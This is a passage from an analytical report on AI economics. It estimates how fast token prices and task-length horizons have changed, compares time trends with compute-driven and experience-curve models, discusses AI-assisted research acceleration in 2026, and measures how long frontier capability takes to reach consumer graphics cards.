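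The slowest price declines are for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo and were measured over about a year and a half. The fastest, 900-fold a year, is for matching GPT-4o on the science questions and is based on four models released within seven months. The last of them, Microsoft's small Phi 4, cost $0.12, compared with $2.19 for the previous cheapest. Without Phi 4, the rate would be about 29-fold a year.

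The table shows how much the threshold matters. It gives the lowest price for two scores on the same test.

| Date | GPT-4's score (33%) | GPT-4 Turbo's score (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $37.50 | no model |
| November 2023 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Early March 2024 | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| Mid-May 2024 | $0.13 | $7.50 |
| Late September 2024 | $0.13 | $2.19 |
| Mid-December 2024 | $0.12 | $0.12 |

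The price of matching GPT-4's score fell sharply within 14 months and then barely changed. The price of matching GPT-4 Turbo's score was still high at the time of that drop, and fell sharply in the second half of 2024. Neither decline fits a smooth exponential well. Epoch AI also warns that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, which would make them look like better value than they are.

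### The price of a whole test

A cheap token is no bargain if a model needs twenty times as many of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to October 2025 and include reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out. They fitted this equation:

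log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main fit includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

Prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When the fit included every model, they fell roughly half as fast. The evidence is strongest for the science questions, with 138 prices for 93 models. It is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, which has only 21 prices and a margin of error wide enough to include no progress.

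As in Epoch AI's data, how fast prices fall depends on the score. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest-scoring group.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. They divided the price trend for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year for better algorithms. That leaves between 1.7-fold and 3.3-fold for hardware and competition together. In one group of mid-scoring models, closed models suddenly became cheaper while open ones did not, which looks like a price war. The method will miss part of the effect of competition if hosts of open models cut their margins over the period.

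The researchers give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's: they counted tokens, they had many more models per benchmark, and their data missed the market's earliest years. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped everything before January 2024. Counting tokens matters mainly for reasoning models, since Epoch AI found that for ordinary models the cost of a whole evaluation had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The wider sample probably explains much of the gap, because a trend through four record-setting models can depend heavily on one of them.

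Although the price of a given level of performance has fallen, the cost of running the newest models through a benchmark has stayed flat or risen, because those models are larger and generate more text.

### Price bands and flagships

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted 60 launch prices and price cuts from 2020 to early 2026 into three market tiers and fitted an exponential to each. Economy models halved in price every 1.10 years and mid-tier models every 1.55 years. For flagship models, the fit explained almost none of the variation in price (R² = 0.031).

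The other two fits are poor as well, with R² of 0.19 and 0.31. Du also does not apply his price tiers strictly. He defines the middle tier as $0.50 to $5 per million input tokens, but its fitted curve starts at $61 and his example of a mid-tier history begins with GPT-4 at $30. Strict bands would have limited how far a price could fall before the model moved down a tier.

Even a clean version of this measure would fall slowly, because the models in each price tier keep improving. A buyer who paid $5 per million tokens in 2024 and again in 2026 got a much better model the second time. Flagship prices barely change as models improve. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2024, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

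| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A test score, price per token | 2021–early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Appenzeller | A test score, price per token | 2021–2024 | 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A test score, price per benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Du, economy tier | Place in the market | 2022–2026 | 1.9-fold |
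| Du, middle tier | Place in the market | 2020–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Du, flagship tier | Place in the market | 2024–2026 | 1.2-fold, poor fit |

Du also found a break in May 2024, after which prices fell faster. In the same few months, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Du interprets the break as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. He reports p = 0.005, but he chose the date by searching for the strongest break, and the usual correction for such a search would make the result borderline. A price war could still plausibly explain the break, and neither a time trend nor an experience curve includes a term for one.

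### Counting the tokens

An experience curve for tokens needs a count of all the tokens served so far, and Google has disclosed more than most companies. Its *Q3 earnings call* adds two figures to the yearly ones Pichai gave: 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October. The running total below assumes that volume grew at a constant rate between disclosures, and that it grew 50-fold a year before May 2024, as it did afterward.

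| Date | Tokens per month | Estimated total so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | 0.03 quadrillion |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 1.5 quadrillion |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 2.9 quadrillion |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 6.3 quadrillion |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 21 quadrillion |

The series implies that volume in October 2025 was 26 times that of October 2024, which fits Google's statement that it grew more than 20-fold. The running total grew about 50-fold in the first year and 14-fold in the second.

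In May 2026, according to Pichai, Google's customers were sending about 19 billion tokens a minute through its API, the paid interface for developers. That is about a quarter of Google's total, and much of the rest comes from features such as search summaries, which few people would buy separately. The total also leaves out other companies, such as OpenAI.

Broader estimates are rougher. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites the newsletter Exponential View for a worldwide total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about four times Google's volume, growing around tenfold a year. Hale (2026), in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, puts China alone at 140 trillion tokens a day after a 1,000-fold rise. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many developers' models, has published a study of 100 trillion tokens, equal to about six hours of use at the estimated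 worldwide rate. The average request in that study had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, so most of the tokens in these totals are probably input.

An alternative measure is the total computing capacity of installed AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The number of tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on the request. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The researchers calculated how long each step takes for arithmetic and for moving data, took the longer time as the limit, and corrected the result against 111 real test runs. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, those chips could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 input tokens, they could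 write only 500 million. Each output token therefore takes about 40 times as much chip time with the longer input, so tokens are not a uniform product.

The same model shows a saving from scale. To write one token, the chips must read all 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, but all the users being served at that moment share the read. In Epoch AI's idealised formula, a rack of 72 chips with 870 simultaneous users produces about six times as many tokens a second as the same rack with 100 users. Adding users beyond 870 brings no further gain. If a provider's service becomes popular, its unit cost will fall as its total output rises, and on an experience curve that fall will look like learning. Goddard's formula for economies of scale describes the saving better, because it depends on current volume and soon stops growing.

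### Learning rates from 2% to 88%

The learning rate implied by prices on the science questions depends heavily on the required score. Between mid-May and mid-December 2024, Google's running total of tokens grew nearly tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings. Over those months, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell from $0.13 to $0.12, which implies a learning rate of 2%. The price of matching GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12, which implies a learning rate of 72%.

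Fitted trends smooth out such jumps, and Sahal's formula converts the trends into learning rates. The table combines four price trends with three measures of production.

| Yearly fall in price | Google's tokens (44-fold a year) | Worldwide tokens (10-fold) | AI chip capacity (3.3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores) | 9% | 15% | 27% |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 26% | 38% | 61% |
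| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, high end) | 34% | 50% | 74% |
| 40-fold (Epoch AI, GPT-4's level) | 49% | 67% | 88% |

The growth rate for Google covers May 2024 to October 2025, almost exactly the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so the 26% and 34% in that column come from the best-matched periods. The 40-fold row mostly covers earlier months. The guess about Google's volume before May 2024 has little effect. If volume had grown tenfold a year until then instead of 50-fold, the 26% and 34% would rise to 28% and 37%.

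Those figures are a little above the learning rate of roughly 20% for solar modules and Wright's aeroplanes. But half the entries in the table exceed 47%, the highest learning rate among the fast-growing products that Lafond and colleagues studied. These data could be used to argue either that tokens behave like an ordinary manufactured product or that they behave differently from any earlier product.

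As with other products, some of the apparent learning may only reflect buyers purchasing more as prices fall. If they purchase 1% more tokens for every 1% fall in price, that response alone would produce an apparent learning rate of 50%. Epoch AI notes that several providers cut their prices substantially over this period, which will have raised the volumes in the table.

The learning rate also depends on which tokens are counted. If only tokens from models at GPT-4's level or above bring down the price of that level, the count starts near zero in March 2023 and doubles many times in its first months, so the learning rate would be lower. The same problem arises with electrolysers, and the data do not resolve it in either case.

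### One company's costs

For language models, the closest available equivalent to Wright's factory cost data is a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. On the company's *Q4 earnings call*, he said Google had cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025 through better models, greater efficiency and fuller use of its machines.

On the series above, Google's running total grew nearly 30-fold in 2025. A 78% fall in unit cost over that growth implies a learning rate of about 27% per doubling. Unlike the price data, this estimate uses cost and output from the same company in the same year, and profit margins do not affect it. But it is a single estimate. Google did not define the unit or hold the quality of its models fixed, and two points would fit a time trend equally well. Fuller use of machines is also partly an economy of scale, and the savings from it stop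 once a data centre is full.

### What a price includes

Prices also include margins. Epoch AI's researchers guess that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, while the developer of Kimi K2.6 charges roughly what it costs to serve. If competition eliminated a 50% margin within a year, the price would halve even without technical progress. That drop could happen only once, so extrapolating a trend that includes it would overstate later falls.

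Du's data show how quickly a competitor can undercut a price. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and a few months later DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its own reasoning model, R1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That assumes DeepSeek was covering its costs, but it may have been selling at a loss to win customers.

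Subsidies distort prices in the other direction. Morales (2026) reports in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that the usage a $200 ChatGPT subscription allows could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices. At that limit, a subscriber pays about one seventieth of the API price. The published price series do not include these subsidized prices.

Du tries to divide the fall in cost among its causes, and attributes almost none of it to chips and about 104% to a residual. The residual is whatever the other terms don't explain, so it combines thinner margins with better software. The result conflicts with the steady gains in computing per dollar described earlier and with the hardware adjustment that Gundlach and colleagues made.

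### A shortage of chips in 2026

The time trend and the experience curve now give different forecasts for token prices, because volume is growing more slowly. Google's API handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. By October 2026 it handled nearly 32 billion, a 4.6-fold rise, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). If Google's whole volume grows at that pace, its running total will grow about 5-fold between May 2026 and May 2027. The 26% and 34% learning rates then imply that the price of a fixed score will fall by a factor of 2 to 3 over the year, while the time trend still implies a factor of 5 to 10.

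Slower growth may reflect scarce chips more than weaker demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The gap is about 3-fold a year, close to the yearly gain Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, so steady algorithmic progress could just about have closed it. Epoch AI expected the price of tokens from large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

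Several companies did run short of computing capacity. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, and made its users pay by the token. In July, Pichai said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Google was still "supply constrained". Supply then grew faster than the spring estimate. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity to serve agents' long requests had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

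Token prices fell during the shortage. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a business spending company, showing that the average price firms paid per token dropped 41% between March and September 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) found that other public indexes fell too.

A 41% fall in six months is equivalent to a 2.9-fold fall over a year. That is slower than the 5-fold to 10-fold falls of 2024 and 2025 and matches the experience curve's forecast. However, Ramp's figure is the average price of whatever firms bought, not the price of a fixed level of performance, so it falls when firms switch to cheaper models and rises when they upgrade to better ones. Epoch AI's researchers calculate that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6,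 after paying for the accompanying input. A firm that moved all its work from Opus to Kimi would cut its average price by 80% without either developer changing a price. Morales reports that firms were turning to Chinese and open-source models to stretch their budgets.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell. More expensive silicon had stopped solar modules from getting cheaper in the mid-2000s. Tokens got cheaper despite more expensive chips, so either each token needed less chip time, providers accepted thinner margins, or buyers settled for smaller models. A price series for a fixed score running through 2026 would show how much of the fall came from progress.

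## Task length and research compute: the most direct test at the frontier

Token prices reflect margins, subsidies and shortages as well as technical progress. The length of the software tasks that models can complete avoids those problems and allows the most direct comparison of time and cumulative effort as explanations for progress at the frontier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks task length as a trend over time, while Whitfill and colleagues model the same measurements as a result of growing compute. Task length measures capability rather than capability density, because it doesn't account for a model's size, training compute or price.

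### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which has this form:

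probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. The parameter k sets how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, and would be a quarter of it if k were 1.

The test set contains more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and automatically scored, so the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. A model's success also varies widely among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

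For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential in calendar time fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

### A model driven by compute

Whitfill and colleagues derive the growth of the horizon from two equations. The first makes the horizon a function F of effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

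horizon = F(A · C)

The second is the equation from the economics of ideas described earlier, in which A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β and E is experimental compute. If E^λ rises faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes A^β rise faster until the two grow at the same rate. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap between the actual rate of algorithmic progress and this one closes within months.

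If training and experimental compute keep the same shares of the total, the two equations combine into one:

growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

The term γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in training compute when algorithms stay the same. The "1" is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of better algorithms. If γ is constant, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon.

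### Sahal's coincidence again

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates. Sahal's result has the same conditions, with falling cost instead of rising capability. If the horizon grows at rate m and compute at rate g, a horizon that doubles every seven months is also proportional to compute^(m/g). For OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal from 2018 to 2025, so the exponent is close to 1. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, so the horizon also rose with roughly the 2.5th power of headcount, which fits the record equally well.

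The causal claim therefore comes from the equations, which contain no term for the date. The forecast changes considerably under a different assumption about what drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, and put γ at 0.454. Together with a seven-month doubling time for the horizon, these figures imply that training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year. If algorithms would have improved at the same rate regardless of spending, halving the growth rate of training compute would slow the horizon's growth by about a quarter.

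| What drives the horizon | Effect of halving compute growth |
|---|---|
| The date alone | None |
| Training compute, plus algorithms that improve with the date | About 26% slower |
| Training compute, experimental compute and human researchers | About 45% slower |
| Training and experimental compute | 50% slower |

The third row is Whitfill and colleagues' own variation, in which they add human labour and let staff keep growing as before.

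### Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, each family's horizons should fall on a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, and the lines should have the same slope. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the horizons of the Qwen models from other benchmarks.

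A single slope for all 30 data points explained most of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). But the lines flattened at the top. Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss raised R² to 0.949. Some flattening remained, and fitting a curve that allowed for it raised R² to 0.972.

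The check covers about four orders of magnitude in training compute, but only two model families. It supports the first equation, since the horizon lengthens fairly regularly with training compute. At a γ of 0.454, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The check provides no evidence about the second equation, because algorithms hardly vary within a family. The second and last rows of the table differ only in whether algorithms improve with experimental compute or with calendar time, and the Llama and Qwen data fit both.

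### 2029 or 2033

To show the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. The projections follow the historical trend until about 2028 and then flatten. The researchers assumed that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate and that compute grows after 2030 at the same rate as in the last projected year.

On this path, models reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 on the time trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. If the doubling time lengthened from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away would be delayed by 14 months and one four doublings away by 28. If larger runs also bring diminishing returns, as the flattening may indicate, the delay for one-week tasks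 grows from two years to seven.

### Returns to research effort

The model treats experimental compute as the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues assume this partly for simplicity, and they say the assumption rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without extra chips.

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When effort grows steadily, the ratio is also the exponent of the experience curve for algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, made by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. That exponent corresponds to a learning rate of 48%, about the same as for hard disk drives.

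The same estimate gives human labour about two thirds of the weight in research and experiments about one third. With compute frozen, algorithms would improve by 0.95 × 0.67, or about 0.64%, for each 1% rise in research labour. If AI agents supply the labour, better algorithms also produce more of it. This feedback loop sustains itself only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises effective research labour by more than about 1.6%. Running more copies of the same agent on the same chips would add only about 1%, so progress would slow over time. To sustain the loop, agents would also have to become better researchers. These weights come from a period when people did the research at OpenAI, and they may not hold for agents.

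The loop matters even well below that threshold. On the same figures, if research compute grew 3.3-fold a year and labour, including agents, grew tenfold instead of 1.6-fold, the horizon would eventually grow about 60% faster. Halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about a quarter, instead of 45%.

Tom Davidson divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues from recent progress at Anthropic that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He also thinks this progress rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, since it roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit. He still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, especially if some algorithms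 work only in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues believe.

### Horizons since 2024

Horizons have grown faster than the original trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised estimate based on more long tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole record, but 131 days for models from 2023 onwards. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tasks, since the older test set gave 165 days for the recent period.

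In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, describes how quickly measured horizons outpaced the old trend. On 14 January 2026, the longest was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

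*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's next estimates in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new test set includes much longer tasks, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

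The table starts from the five-hour task length of late 2025 and projects one year ahead. The compute forecast uses OpenAI's growth of about 3-fold a year and an exponent of 1.

| Method | Forecast for late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute-driven model | 15 hours |
| Time trend, whole record | 18 hours |
| Time trend, from 2023 onwards | 35 hours |
| METR's measurement | About 40 hours |

The compute-driven model and the long time trend missed by similar amounts because compute growth had barely changed. The trend fitted to recent years did best because it already included some of the acceleration, but it does not explain what caused it. At a 3.6-month doubling time, models would reach one-month tasks (about 170 working hours) in mid-2027, earlier than both the 2029 and 2033 forecasts.

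### How much of the acceleration is real

METR's time horizons depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, but this remains untested.

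Doubling the horizon also takes more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the horizon overstates progress in those years. Correcting for this would make the speed-up since then look larger.

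Ramez Naam disputes how well these results apply outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. METR itself notes that agents do worse on messy tasks. The acceleration is well supported for tasks that a program can score, but much less so for the rest of research.

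### Did compute speed up too?

If the horizon's growth rate has nearly doubled on a log scale, from 3.3-fold to tenfold a year, compute growth must have nearly doubled too under the compute-driven model. It did not at OpenAI, where Epoch AI estimates that compute grew about 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 and may grow 2.5-fold a year up to 2027.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than OpenAI's, at about 4-fold a year against 3-fold. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Growth may have sped up. An earlier Epoch AI breakdown gave Anthropic about $6.8 billion of compute in 2025, which implies 4-fold growth a year from 2023 to 2025 and nearly 5-fold since. The two estimates may not count the same things, but even if they do, a rise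 from 4-fold to 5-fold would make the horizon grow only about 15% faster.

Total spending also includes the cost of serving customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. Its revenue has since risen sharply, so research compute may have grown more slowly than the total.

Developers can also reallocate their existing compute. Final training runs use a minority of research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, so a company can quickly enlarge one run by cutting back on experiments. Todd suspected in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that something similar explained the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable Anthropic model from spring 2026. The new estimates in November weaken that explanation, because later models should have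 been closer to the old trend if the jump came from a single oversized run.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, credits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Developers initially used very little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the compute budget. METR's latest doubling time does not show a slowdown yet.

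With a lag, the compute explanation could also account for the acceleration of 2024, but not for a faster pace in 2026. Sales of AI computing power surged in 2023, so the timing fits 2024 if new chips take a year or more to produce better models. By 2026, sales had been growing more slowly for more than two years.

### Agents as a second input

The other input that could have sped up is research labour. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their main measure was Anthropic's version of the capabilities index described earlier, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period was already fast,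 since the public index had sped up in April 2024.

Under the compute-driven model, a 1.9-fold acceleration from a base of 4-fold yearly growth would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year. No estimate of Anthropic's spending comes near that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

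The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. At 1.1, compute growth of 4.6-fold a year would be enough, and Anthropic may have reached that. The reasons for the 80% are also not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

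*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce a doubling. Cotra reasons that training compute was growing no faster, so algorithms had to improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiments contribute equally, the labour needed rises with the square of that speed-up, to 4 to 9 times as much. Faster progress also makes ideas harder to find sooner, so she raises the figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

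Her result is sensitive to the weight on labour. With the two-thirds weight estimated for OpenAI, the first step gives about 3 to 5 times as much labour instead of 4 to 9. Her result also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it is not independent evidence that it did. Kwa (2026) started instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, he concludes that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

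The timing supports agents as a cause of the 2026 speed-up but not of the earlier one. At OpenAI, the agents' total runtime passed that of human staff only in June 2026, two years after horizons began to grow faster. An experience curve based on research effort can therefore explain the latest year, but 2024 and 2025 need another explanation, such as reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues chose total research compute as their measure before the 2026 data existed, and horizons have since grown about twice as fast as it predicts. Agent labour fits the data better, but nobody used it to make a comparable forecast, so that fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

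The model's main prediction, that horizon growth slows when compute growth slows, remains untested. A shortage of money seems unlikely to force a slowdown soon, because Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it committed before the company's revenue surged. If OpenAI's compute growth fell from 3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, its horizon growth should slow by about 17%. That is not much more than the 10% by which the estimated doubling time can change depending on how an analyst treats the human times.

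## When frontier capability reaches consumer hardware

METR's time horizons and the capability indexes describe what the best models do in their developers' data centres. People get the same ability at home only when somebody releases a model that matches those scores and fits on their own machine. This delay, the consumer lag, begins with the open-weight lag, which is the time until any downloadable model matches the frontier, however many servers it needs. The rest is the time until a model with a few tens of billions of parameters or fewer reaches the same scores.

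### One gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the frontier with the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. The cards were Nvidia's RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, and its successor the RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes and a price below $2,500. The researchers worked out the largest model each card could hold from this sum:

memory used = weights + cache + overhead

The weights are the stored parameters. The researchers assumed 4-bit quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels and takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter. The cache holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. At 8,000 tokens it takes about 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is 7% more than a gigabyte), and other software takes about 2. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 =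 22.2 gibibytes, just under the 22.4 on an RTX 4090. The limit for an RTX 5090 is about 40 billion parameters.

For each of four measures, the researchers fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to frontier models' scores. The lag is the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
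| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by users who compare two answers | 12.4 months |

The top three rows are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena figure fits that warning. The lag on LM Arena is five months longer than on the science questions, and developers can't train on answers to questions that users haven't written yet.

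LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B is a typical case. It came out on 15 July 2025 and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% when it came out on 5 December 2024, so the lag was a little over seven months. The two models were also close on MMLU-Pro (82% and 84%) and on the composite index (51 and 52). By July, though, the frontier score on GPQA Diamond had reached 87%.

An RTX 5090 may not reproduce EXAONE's 74%. The researchers took scores from leaderboards and developers, not from runs on a gaming card. Reasoning models could already average 20,000 tokens an answer, and an answer that long needs a cache of about 15 gibibytes. EXAONE's weights take another 16, so the total with overhead is 33 gibibytes, but the card has just under 30. It has room for about 14,000 tokens alongside the model, and anything longer needs a more compact cache.

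### Laptops, phones and newer evidence

The same data allow a rough estimate for smaller devices. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that takes up about 4.4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, on a par with o1-mini, which was released eight and a half months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it only matched GPT-4o, which was by then a year old.

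Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough to run on a good phone, also scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, 11 months behind the frontier. It scored 52% on MMLU-Pro, which the frontier had passed by February 2024, 17 months earlier. The lag is therefore longer on a broader test of knowledge than on a narrow test of reasoning, and the difference grows as the model shrinks.

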